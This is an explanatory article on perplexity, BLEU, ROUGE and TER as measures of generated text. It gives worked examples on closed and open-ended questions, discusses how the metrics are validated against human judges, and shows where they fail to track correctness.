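# Perplexity, BLEU, ROUGE and TER as measures of generated text, on closed and open-ended questions

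## What the four scores compare, and what human judges are asked

Perplexity, BLEU, ROUGE and TER are automatic scores that researchers use to assess programs that translate, summarise, hold conversations and answer questions. Each reduces a text, or a collection of texts, to a single number. Much of their appeal is that they are cheap. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues complained that human evaluations of translation could take months and required labour that nobody could reuse. They offered their score as "an automated understudy to skilled human judges", for developers who needed quick or frequent results. How well any of the four scores can stand in for a reader depends on what it compares and on the kind of question the text is answering.

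### What goes into each score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Perplexity turns those probabilities into one number that measures how predictable a text is to the model, with lower numbers meaning more predictable text. It doesn't require a reference (a human-written text to compare with).

Two different measurements are called perplexity. Held-out perplexity scores a model on how well it predicts each token of human text that was absent from its training data, so a low score is evidence that the model predicts human writing well. Generative perplexity scores a system's output using the probabilities that a separate model assigns to it. A low score is evidence only that the scoring model could have predicted the output.

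Unlike perplexity, BLEU, ROUGE and TER compare the generated text with a reference and use no model. BLEU and ROUGE are overlap scores that count shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens ("liquid water" is a 2-gram). BLEU measures how many of the generated text's n-grams occur in the reference, and ROUGE measures how many of the reference's n-grams occur in the generated text. TER (translation edit rate) is the number of edits needed to turn the text into its reference, divided by the reference's length.

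| Score | Input | Better value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out perplexity | Human text, plus the probabilities of the model under test | Lower |
| Generative perplexity | The system's text, plus the probabilities of a separate model | Lower, by convention |
| BLEU and ROUGE | The system's text, plus one or more references | Higher |
| TER | The system's text, plus one or more references | Lower |

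BLEU, ROUGE and TER are calculated without using the question, and none of the four scores involves checking whether a sentence is true. Any link between the scores and truth depends on the reference or the text that trained the model.

### Closed and open-ended questions

A closed question has one accepted answer or a fixed list of options. An open-ended question has many acceptable answers, which may differ in wording or content. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) note in *Text Generation*, a review of 257 papers, that simple text matching is enough to mark a multiple-choice answer, while free answers are hard to evaluate when the source does not directly indicate a correct answer.

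Open-ended questions often call for a long-form answer, meaning a paragraph or more. Research has moved towards this kind of writing. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) counted papers on free-form generation, excluding translation and code, at the main computational linguistics conferences. The share of such papers rose from around 30% in 2023 and 2024 to around 50% in 2025.

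One pair of questions will serve as an example for all four scores.

| | Closed | Open-ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | What is the capital of Australia? | Why does ice float on water? |
| Reference | The capital of Australia is Canberra | Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water |
| Right answer | Canberra | Water expands when it freezes so the solid weighs less per litre |
| Wrong answer | The capital of Australia is Sydney | Ice floats because it is more dense than liquid water |

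Each wrong answer differs from its reference by one word. The right answer to the closed question is a word from the reference, while the right answer to the open-ended question gives the reference's explanation in almost entirely different words. Other right answers to the open-ended question could differ in content too, for instance by starting from the open lattice that water molecules form in ice.

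### What human judges are asked

Researchers check all four scores against the opinions of human readers, which they collect in two main ways. Judges either rate texts one at a time or choose between texts (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020, *Evaluation of Text Generation*). A rating may be a yes or no, or a point on a Likert scale, which has fixed steps from, say, 1 for very poor to 5 for very good. Judges sometimes agree with each other more when they choose than when they rate. But a choice does not show how good the texts are, because someone who has to pick between two false explanations of why ice floats will still pick one. Of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues read by hand, 26% collected yes-or-no judgements, 22% pairwise choices, 22% Likert ratings and 21% ratings on some other numeric scale.

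Judges who rate texts often score several qualities separately. Fluency covers only grammar, spelling, word choice and style, so a judge can rate it without seeing the question. Coherence is how well the parts of a text fit together and follow from one another. Correctness is whether what the text says is true and answers the question, and completeness is whether it includes everything it should. A text can have some of these qualities without the others. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is fluent but false. The answer "Canberra" is correct and complete, but too short to rate for coherence.

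*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026; NLG is natural language generation) has the largest count of what researchers ask judges to assess. It used language models to extract evaluation details from conference papers published from 2020 to 2025. Fluency was the most common criterion for human judges, appearing in 806 papers. Factual truth appeared in 778, correctness of outputs in 694, coherence in 630 and completeness (the absence of omissions) in 408.

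Judges also disagree with one another, and this limits how much anyone can demand of an automatic score. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of texts to which two judges give the same verdict. It flatters them when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two judges mark 100 answers, each marks 70 of them right, and they agree on 80. Two people handing out verdicts at random in those proportions would agree on 58% of answers (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

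κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Mei and colleagues' annotators similarly matched the lead authors' consensus on 81% of yes-or-no questions, but kappa was only 0.51. Fleiss's kappa handles more than two judges. Krippendorff's alpha lets researchers weight disagreements, so that scores of 1 and 5 count as a larger disagreement than scores of 4 and 5.

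Celikyilmaz and colleagues report that agreement between human judges of generated text tends to be low by the usual standards. They also pass on the argument that forcing it higher may be a mistake, since language is varied and readers legitimately differ. A more serious problem is that many studies don't report agreement at all. In the papers that Mei and colleagues read, the most common number of judges was three, and only 51% of the papers with more than one judge reported how far the judges agreed.

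### Comparing a score with the judges

A metric can replace human judges only after someone has shown that its scores agree with theirs. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, argues that the use of any metric depends entirely on such validation studies, which usually report a correlation.

Pearson correlation measures how close the points would lie to a straight line if a researcher plotted the metric's scores (y) against the human ratings (x):

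r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The bars mark averages. The result runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 1 means that scores rise with human ratings in a nearly straight line. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order counts. If judges rate four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a metric scores them 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.90, the order is identical and Spearman correlation is exactly 1. Pearson correlation is only about 0.81, because the last score is far above the line through the other three. For perplexity and TER, where lower is better, agreement with judges appears as a negative correlation.

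When judges choose between two answers, researchers can use pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the metric gives the better score to the answer the judge preferred. Random guessing would reach about 50% with ties excluded. Researchers should also report how often the judges agree with each other. If a second judge makes the same choice as the first on only 70% of pairs, a metric with 68% accuracy matches the first judge almost as often as another person would.

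A metric can rank whole systems well and still be a poor guide to single answers. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) compared 21 automatic metrics with human ratings and found that the metrics reflected judgements of individual outputs only weakly but performed reliably at the system level. This is mostly because averaging over many answers cancels most of the metric's error. Suppose system A's answers should score 0.1 higher than system B's on average, and the metric's error on any one answer has a standard deviation of 1. The metric will favour A about 53% of the time on a single pair of answers, which is barely better than chance, but about 99% of the time when its scores are averaged over 1,000 answers from each system.

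Averaging cancels a metric's errors only if they are independent. If a metric systematically gives higher scores for one habit, such as copying the reference's phrasing, it will do so in all 1,000 answers, and averaging will not remove the bias. A system-level correlation may be enough for a developer who wants to know whether this week's system beats last week's, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer is right.

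BLEU also depends on how it is averaged, so two papers that both report it may have measured noticeably different things. Researchers usually pool matches over a whole test set and divide once, which gives long texts more weight, but they can also score each text and take the mean. In a simplified case, with a one-word answer that matches fully and a twenty-word answer that matches on five words, pooling gives 6/21, or 0.29, and the mean of the two scores is 0.63. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, computed both versions of BLEU for 492 sets of machine translations. The Pearson correlation between the two was only 0.48, and the mean of the single-text scores followed human ratings much more closely. The sets span 147 language pairs, and BLEU values are hard to compare across them, so the gap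 may be a different size within one language or task.

### How widely researchers still report the four scores

The older scores remain common in the 257 papers covered by Becker and colleagues' review, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in August 2026. BLEU is the most frequent metric, appearing in 69 papers. ROUGE follows with 46, and perplexity appears in 23. TER is not listed, but word error rate, a similar measure that also counts edits, appears in 11.

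Those numbers are out of at most 94 papers, not all 257, because Becker and colleagues counted only papers from 2017 to 2023 that their systematic search found. That search supplied 94 papers, and they added the other 163 later from citations and targeted searches. BLEU therefore features in at least 73% of the eligible papers. However, a paper qualifies if it proposes, surveys or applies a metric, so some of the 69 discuss BLEU without scoring anything with it.

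Similarly, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, recorded 95 uses of BLEU, 92 of ROUGE and 32 of perplexity in 110 papers from 2023. Few papers now use TER, even in translation, the field it came from. Cavalin and colleagues found it in 4.3% of 345 recent translation papers, against 98.8% for BLEU. Use of BLEU also seems to be slowly declining. Yang and colleagues found it in 88.6% of translation papers in 2020 and 61.8% in 2025. Over the same years, the share of generation papers using an LLM judge, a language model that researchers ask to grade or compare texts, rose from almost none to 46%, overtaking human evaluation at 43%. The share using automatic metrics of some kind stayed at about 95%, because most researchers use the newer methods alongside the old scores.

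Schmidtová and colleagues found no stated reason for 77% of the metric uses they recorded, and most of the papers either had no human evaluation or did not check whether the metrics agreed with it. When Yang and colleagues read 50 papers closely, the few that interpreted BLEU treated it variously as a measure of coherence, content retention or relevance. Perplexity was treated variously as a measure of fluency, coherence or style.

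## Perplexity: how predictable a text is to a model

A language model works through a text from left to right, and at each position perplexity uses only the probability that the model gives to the token that does come next. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. That number shrinks with every extra token, so on its own it would make almost any long text look less predictable than a short one. Perplexity corrects for length by taking the Nth root, where N is the number of tokens, and inverts the result so that lower means more predictable:

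perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ is the probability of the second token given the first, and so on. Software works with logarithms, because a computer would round the product of thousands of small probabilities to zero. In that form, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

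The average inside the brackets is the cross-entropy loss, which language models are trained to minimize. Many papers report only the loss, so readers have to take its exponential to get the perplexity. A model with a loss of 2.61 on validation text, which developers keep out of training, has a perplexity of exp(2.61), or 13.6, on that text.

### Scoring the capital of Australia

Suppose that each word of "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is one token, and that a model gives each of the first five words a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" a probability of 0.25. The product of these probabilities is 0.5⁵ × 0.25, or 0.0078, and the perplexity is 2.24. If the model also gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 in the same position, the false sentence has a product of 0.5⁶, or 0.0156, and a lower, and therefore better, perplexity of 2.00.

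A weak model could easily produce probabilities like these, because it may learn that "Sydney" often appears near "Australia" before it learns which city is the capital. A stronger model might give "Canberra" 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.03. The true sentence would then have a perplexity of 1.80 and the false one 3.20. Perplexity can separate true from false here only because the model already gives the correct answer a higher probability.

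A perplexity of 2.00 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely words at every step. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* illustrates this with a language of three words (red, green and blue). A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue".

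Jelinek and colleagues introduced perplexity in 1977 to compare the difficulty of speech recognition tasks, after showing with counterexamples that vocabulary size was a poor guide to it. A task with a large vocabulary is easy if the grammar nearly always leaves only two candidates for the next word. For one IBM task they reported a perplexity of 21.11 per word and 2.14 per phone (a single speech sound), so even then the value depended on the unit.

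### One name, three measurements

Held-out perplexity is a property of the model under test. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. A model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962. Using the previous word lowered it to 170, and using the previous two words lowered it to 109. These scores are evidence of which model predicts newspaper text best, but not of the quality of any answer, because the models have not written one. The comparison also fails if a model's training data included the test text, because its perplexity will then be artificially low.

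Researchers also measure the perplexity of a reference answer by feeding the model the question and scoring only the tokens of the answer. With the probabilities above, "Canberra" has a perplexity of 4 and "Sydney" has a perplexity of 2. On a closed question this comes close to measuring correctness, because a researcher can score every option and check whether the right one is the most probable. It also registers partial progress, such as when a model raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.01 to 0.25 but still answers "Sydney". Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, scored reference answers for this reason. Their models had at most 600 million parameters and did little better than chance on school mathematics, trivia and programming tests, but the probability they gave to the correct responses was still informative.

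On an open-ended question, a reference answer is only one of many good answers. The reference answer to why ice floats has ten words. Suppose model A always answers correctly and spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 wordings, including the reference. It gives the reference a probability of 0.001, for a perplexity of 2.00. Model B writes the reference half the time and "Ice floats because it is more dense than liquid water" the other half. It gives the reference a probability of 0.5, for a perplexity of 1.07. Model B therefore has a much better perplexity than model A, although half of its answers are wrong.

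Low generative perplexity can be evidence that a system's text resembles what the scoring model learned to predict, which often includes ordinary grammar and common phrasing. Different scoring models give different values, so results from two papers are comparable only if both used the same one. A system can also lower its generative perplexity by writing blander or more repetitive text.

Perplexity has been better evidence of correctness when a model scores its own answers. In *ReThinker* (2026), a system for scientific reasoning, a selector chose repeatedly between candidate answers, and correct answers tended to have lower perplexity than incorrect ones. The selector began with 141 correct choices. With perplexity as a guide, it gained seven more in the next round, and without it the number fell. This small gain suggests that a capable model's confidence is some indication of whether it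 is right. It does not help detect errors that the model makes confidently, such as preferring "Sydney".

### Tokenisers and bits per byte

A tokeniser is the program that cuts text into tokens, and different models use different ones. A second model might cut "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra", giving "Can" a probability of 0.25 and "berra" a probability of 1 after it. Both models would give the whole sentence a probability of 0.0078, but the second would average over seven tokens instead of six, so its perplexity would be 2.00 instead of 2.24. A model that read single characters and gave the sentence the same probability would average over 36 of them and have a perplexity of 1.14. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* notes that a character-level model can have a far lower perplexity than a word-level model without being better. According to Jurafsky and Martin, two perplexities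 are comparable only if the models have identical vocabularies.

Bits per byte solves this by dividing by the length of the text itself, which is the same whatever the tokeniser:

bits per byte = −log₂(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N) / number of bytes

Each halving of the probability adds one bit. The true sentence has a probability of 1/128, or seven halvings, so it takes seven bits. It is 36 bytes long, which gives 0.19 bits per byte for all three models. The false sentence takes six bits over 34 bytes, or 0.18 bits per byte. Bits per byte makes the models comparable, but the false sentence still scores slightly better than the true one.

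Some researchers use bits per character, which equals bits per byte for plain English text but not for accented letters or Chinese characters, which take more than one byte each. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) expresses it as the loss per token multiplied by the number of tokens per character. Models from one family usually share a tokeniser, so the number of tokens per character is constant and the loss per token is enough to rank them.

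Neither unit makes comparisons between models completely fair. A model that can look further back in a text has more information to predict the next token. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, therefore gave all their models the same window of 1,900 tokens. The test text matters too, since a model trained mostly on code will score poorly on newspaper articles in any unit.

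### Held-out perplexity and ability

In speech recognition, a language model helps the recogniser choose between words that sound alike. Recognisers are usually judged by word error rate, which is the number of word edits that separate the transcript from what the speaker said, divided by the number of words spoken. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* reports results from an experiment in which Lee and Chen changed only the language model. A model that used the previous two words had a perplexity of 58, and the recogniser's error rate was 5.1%. With only the previous word, perplexity was 110 and the error rate was 7.4%. With no context, the figures were 742 and 32.8%. At a perplexity of 4,987, about what a model gets by treating 5,000 words as equally likely, the error rate was 69.2%.

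Perplexity is a less dependable guide to word error rate when the models differ in kind. Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld (1998), in *Evaluation Metrics for Language Models*, found that the two correlated well among n-gram models trained on data similar to the test data, but not across a wider range of models. Clarkson and Robinson (1999), in *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, described the weakness of the correlation as a major problem for developers.

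*Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2006) offers a likely reason. Perplexity uses only the probability of the correct word, but a recogniser has to choose between that word and the alternatives. Suppose one model gives the correct word a probability of 0.3 and a sound-alike 0.4, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.01. The first model has the better perplexity, but it favours the wrong word.

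For large language models the correlation is much stronger. Huang and colleagues compared 31 public models from many organisations on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. For each subject they measured bits per character on about 100 million characters or more of text, using web pages for knowledge, code from GitHub for programming and mathematics papers for mathematics. They used recent text to reduce the chance that a model had trained on it. The Pearson correlation between average bits per character and average benchmark score was −0.93, and a straight line predicted the scores with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points.

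The correlation was weaker when the text did not match the skill, for instance when the researchers used code to predict general knowledge. They also excluded the three Qwen models from the mathematics result. Those models did better than their bits per character predicted, and their probabilities suggested that their training data had included the benchmark questions. Excluding them is reasonable, but it raises the reported correlation.

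All 12 benchmarks have answers that a program can check, such as a multiple-choice option, a number or code that must pass tests. Huang and colleagues' finding that held-out perplexity predicts success therefore applies to closed questions and similar tasks. It doesn't extend to the coherence or completeness of long-form answers, which none of the benchmarks asked for.

Xuyang and colleagues later refined the finding by testing programming models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several programming languages. A straight line fitted poorly, with an error of 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fitting the logarithm of the score cut the error to 0.057, with a Pearson correlation of −0.956. On this curve, each equal drop in bits per character multiplies the benchmark score by the same factor, so a small drop raises the score most for the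 strongest models. Xuyang and colleagues think the earlier straight line was one end of this curve. The fit was clearly worse for each kind of task taken separately.

Both studies compared finished models from different developers. Qin and colleagues instead trained their own, with 14 million to 600 million parameters, and varied how much text each model was trained on and whether it was trained on that text once, repeatedly or in paraphrase. Models with the same bits per byte on validation text scored about the same on benchmarks, however they had been trained. This makes perplexity more practical than benchmarks for developers of small models. *Crown, Frame, Reverse* (2025), a study of model architecture, relied on validation perplexity because early experiments with 4 billion training tokens showed no sign of learning on any benchmark. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that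 even somewhat larger models, with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, give noisy results on single tasks.

Small differences in perplexity are a weaker guide to accuracy. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared a baseline with seven ways of getting more out of limited training data. All seven lowered the validation loss and raised average accuracy above the baseline's 41.0%. But the most accurate model, at 43.3%, had the third-lowest loss, 3.870 (a perplexity of about 48), while the lowest was 3.792 (about 44). The accuracies were so close that noise in the benchmarks could explain the mismatch.

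### Where perplexity and ability part ways

Perplexity depends on how confident a model is as well as on how often it is right, and the two can pull in opposite directions. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work this out for a simple case in which a model answers questions with two options and is equally confident every time. If a is the share of questions it gets right and c is the probability it gives to its chosen option, then:

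ln(perplexity) = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

On two-choice questions, a model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.75 has a perplexity of 1.66. A model that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a perplexity of 2.01, which is worse than the first model and slightly worse than a coin toss (2.00). When the second model is wrong, it gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.01, and these few cases dominate the average log-probability. It would need an accuracy of about 89% to match the first model's perplexity. Developers may well want to penalise confident mistakes, but ranking models by perplexity can then give a different order from ranking them by accuracy.

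Veličković and colleagues also prove that if a model of a common design copies some sufficiently long string of zeros and ones correctly and with near-certainty, there must be another such string that it copies wrongly while its perplexity stays close to 1, the best possible value. This is largely because perplexity averages over tokens, so one token with a probability of 0.01 among 99 certain ones gives a perplexity of only 1.05.

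Further training can also change the ranking. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a one-billion-parameter model that differed only in weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks a model's weights. The version with the standard setting had the best validation loss, 2.6088, which is a perplexity of 13.6. Two versions with stronger weight decay had losses of 2.6208 and 2.7064, or perplexities of 13.7 and 15.0. After all three had trained further on reasoning questions, these two did noticeably better than the standard version. Han and colleagues still found that lower loss usually went with better results, though they had at most ten models in any group. Choosing the model with the lowest perplexity is therefore a sensible default, but a model with higher perplexity can learn more from further training.

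Most people use models that have been through instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses. Before tuning, a model might continue "What is the capital of Australia?" with another quiz question, which is plausible but doesn't help the person asking. Afterwards, it is more likely to answer. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that instruction tuning can make a model more useful without improving its perplexity on unrelated text. Two models with similar perplexity can therefore behave quite differently as assistants. Huang and colleagues left tuned models out of their comparison because tuning fits a model to requests and responses, so it no longer predicts arbitrary text as a general-purpose model would.

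Xuyang and colleagues found a case of a model doing better on a test without learning the subject. Before measuring the models' ability, they briefly trained each one on 4,995 examples of correctly formatted code, chosen to resemble material the models had already seen. StarCoder2-3B gave 136 empty answers on a programming benchmark before this training and one after it.

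## BLEU and ROUGE: how much wording a text shares with a reference

BLEU and ROUGE both count the n-grams that a generated text shares with a reference. BLEU divides this count by the number of n-grams in the generated text, which gives precision, and ROUGE divides it by the number in the reference, which gives recall.

### Calculating BLEU

Repeating common words can inflate plain precision. In an example from Papineni and colleagues, the translation is "the" repeated seven times and the reference is "The cat is on the mat". All seven words occur in the reference, so plain precision is 7/7. BLEU instead uses clipped precision, in which an n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, so clipped precision is 2/7. With several references, the limit is the highest count in any one of them.

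BLEU combines the clipped precisions for runs of one, two, three and four words (p₁ to p₄). Single-word matches mostly indicate the right content, and longer matches indicate fluency. Precision falls steeply as n grows, so an ordinary average would mainly reflect p₁. BLEU therefore uses the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four precisions. A maximum length of four words gave the best correlation with human judgments, although three or five worked about as well.

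Precision alone would also favour very short texts. The two-word translation "of the" has perfect precision against any reference that contains that phrase. Measuring recall as well is the usual remedy, but Papineni and colleagues rejected it because they wanted to use several references at once. If three translators chose "always", "invariably" and "perpetually", a good translation needs only one of those words, yet "I always invariably perpetually do" would have better recall than "I always do". They multiplied the score by a brevity penalty (BP) instead:

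BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, otherwise e^(1 − r/c)

Here c is the length of the generated text and r is the length of the reference, or of the reference closest in length if there are several. A text half as long as its reference has a brevity penalty of e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Texts that are too long need no separate penalty, because the extra words already lower precision. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, but many papers multiply it by 100 and report differences in "points".

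BLEU pools matches and lengths over a whole test set, so the set can score well even if one of its texts would score almost nothing alone. Scored alone, "Canberra" is one word against a six-word reference, so its brevity penalty is e⁻⁵, or 0.007. A test set that contains only "Canberra" and an exact copy of the ice reference has 11 generated words, all of which match, against 16 reference words. Its pooled BLEU is 0.63.

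Pooling also hides a weakness of the geometric mean, which is zero whenever any of the four precisions is zero. Papineni and colleagues expected this to be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size, but it is common in single texts. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) point out that researchers often score single sentences against one reference, even though BLEU was meant for large documents and several references.

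The usual fix is smoothing, which replaces a zero precision with a small positive number that can be chosen in several ways. The correct answer about ice has 12 words, of which three ("water", "it" and "less") match the reference, and no run of two or more words matches. One method counts the first empty precision as half a match, the next as a quarter and the next as an eighth, which gives a BLEU of 0.04. Another adds one to the top and bottom of each fraction after p₁ and gives 0.12. Smoothing can't give "Canberra" a high score, because the brevity penalty limits it to 0.007 even if every precision is perfect.

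### Calculating ROUGE

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, adapted n-gram counting to summaries. ROUGE is a family of scores, and its simplest member is ROUGE-N:

ROUGE-N = n-grams in the reference that the generated text matches / all n-grams in the reference

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. Lin tested the scores on summaries from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a large summarisation evaluation. Recall suited DUC because the organisers limited the length of the summaries. Without a limit, longer texts have an advantage. "The capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney or Melbourne" contains every word of the reference, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 1.

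Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Only six of the ten words in the hedged answer occur in the reference, so its precision is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.75.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. Recall is the length of this subsequence divided by the length of the reference, and precision is its length divided by the length of the generated text. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have the same ROUGE-2 because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L is 0.75 for the first sentence, which keeps three words in order, and 0.50 for the second, which keeps two. For summaries of several sentences, the program compares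 each reference sentence with every generated sentence and counts all the reference words that belong to any of the common subsequences.

When there are several references, Lin scores the summary against each one and takes the highest score. The original software leaves out one reference at a time, takes the best score among those that remain and averages these best scores. If a summary scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 against three references, the best scores are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, and the average is 0.57. Researchers can then score each human summary against the other human summaries in the same way and compare people with systems fairly.

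### Scoring the four answers

The table gives each score for the four answers introduced earlier, without smoothing, capital letters or punctuation. The ROUGE figures are F1.

| Answer | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney" (wrong) | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| "Canberra" (right) | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| "Ice floats because it is more dense than liquid water" (wrong) | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
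| "Water expands when it freezes so the solid weighs less per litre" (right) | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.18 |

Both wrong answers beat the right ones on all four scores. For the Sydney sentence, the clipped precisions are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3. Their product is 1/3, and its fourth root is 0.76. For "more dense", the precisions are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, and the fourth root of their product is 0.66. Getting a word wrong loses a few n-gram matches, and the number lost is the same whether the word is "Canberra" or "of" in the same position. A question-answering system can exploit this by repeating the wording of the question.

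BLEU and ROUGE-L also depend on word order. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is correct, and its ROUGE-1 is 1 because it has every word of the reference. But its BLEU is 0.56 and its ROUGE-L is 0.67, both lower than the Sydney sentence's.

A simple solution for the closed question is to use a short answer as the reference. If the reference is "Canberra", the right answer matches it completely and the Sydney sentence shares no words with it. This doesn't work for the open-ended question, where adding references helps only if one happens to resemble the answer. With "Water expands as it freezes so ice weighs less per litre" as a second reference, the BLEU of the correct answer rises from 0 to 0.34, which is still about half the score of the wrong answer.

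### The original tests

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on about 500 sentences from 40 Chinese news stories, each in five English versions. Three came from commercial translation systems and two from people, one of whom was not a native speaker of either language. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers living in the United States rated the translations of 50 of the sentences from 1 to 5. The five versions' BLEU scores correlated with their average ratings at 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

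These are impressive numbers from a small test. The 0.99 is a correlation with fluency, because the English speakers rated only readability. A correlation over five points also depends heavily on any large gap between them. The two people scored 0.19 and 0.26 and the best machine scored 0.09, so a metric that did little more than separate people from the machines of 2002 would have correlated well. But BLEU also put the two closest machines, at 0.083 and 0.093, in the same order as the judges did.

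BLEU suits translation partly because a source sentence fixes the content of its translations, so two good ones usually share names, numbers and many phrases. Good translations still differ a good deal, which is why the better human translator scored only 0.26 against two other professionals. Papineni and colleagues admitted that BLEU can be unfair to a single sentence, such as when a system writes "East Asian economy" and every reference has "economy of East Asia". They relied on such errors cancelling out over hundreds of sentences and several translators, and they ranked whole systems, not individual translations.

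Answers to an open-ended question aren't constrained by a source sentence, as translations are. Summaries fall in between, because the document limits what a summary can say but the writer chooses what to include. Lin's test on summaries is therefore harder for an overlap score than a test on translations. He used DUC data from 2001 to 2003, in which human judges had estimated how much of one human-written summary's content each system's summary covered. He then calculated the Pearson correlation between the systems' average ROUGE scores and their average coverage. The table shows his results with one reference and no changes to the text.

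| Task | Summaries judged per system | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One document, 100 words, 2001 | 149 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| One document, 100 words, 2002 | 295 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One document, 10 words, 2003 | 624 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Several documents, 100 words, 2001 | 29 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Several documents, 100 words, 2002 | 59 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
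| Several documents, 100 words, 2003 | 30 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

ROUGE scores correlated well with human scores for summaries of one document, but much less for summaries of several. Lin suspected that about 30 summaries per system were too few for stable human scores. That may be part of the reason, but writers summarising several documents also have more material to choose from, so two good summaries are likely to overlap less.

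The best version of ROUGE also changed with the task. ROUGE-2 was among the best for 100-word summaries but poor for 10-word ones. For the 2001 multi-document summaries, removing stopwords (common words such as "the" and "of") raised the correlation of ROUGE-1 from 0.48 to 0.86. Lin compared 17 versions under several settings, so chance probably raised some of the highest correlations. Human coverage scores measure only content, so a high correlation with them is no evidence that ROUGE can detect incoherent writing or false statements.

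### Later tests in translation

Shared wording is weak evidence of how well the parts of a text fit together. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn showed that many rearrangements of a translation can score at least as well on BLEU as the original. A program can cut the translation wherever two neighbouring words don't form a pair in the reference, then reorder the pieces without losing a match. If the translation has k words and b matching pairs, this gives (k − b)! orderings. One 18-word translation with 10 matching pairs had 8!, or 40,320, and some translations from a 2005 evaluation had more than 10⁷³.

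The wrong answer about ice has ten words and seven matching pairs, so it divides into three pieces that can be arranged in six orders without breaking a matching pair. One order is "dense than liquid water more ice floats because it is". Its BLEU, 0.66, and its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 are the same as for the original wrong answer, but ROUGE-L falls from 0.90 to 0.50. Shuffling whole sentences in a long document causes a similar problem on a larger scale.

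Callison-Burch and colleagues also found that BLEU misranked real systems. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, the entry that judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among machine translations of phrases and editing the result. The other entries all came from statistical systems, which translate by combining phrases learned from existing translations, and most had been tuned to raise BLEU. BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in ratings of how much meaning each system preserved (R², the square of the Pearson correlation) when the human-edited entry was included, and 87% when it was left out.

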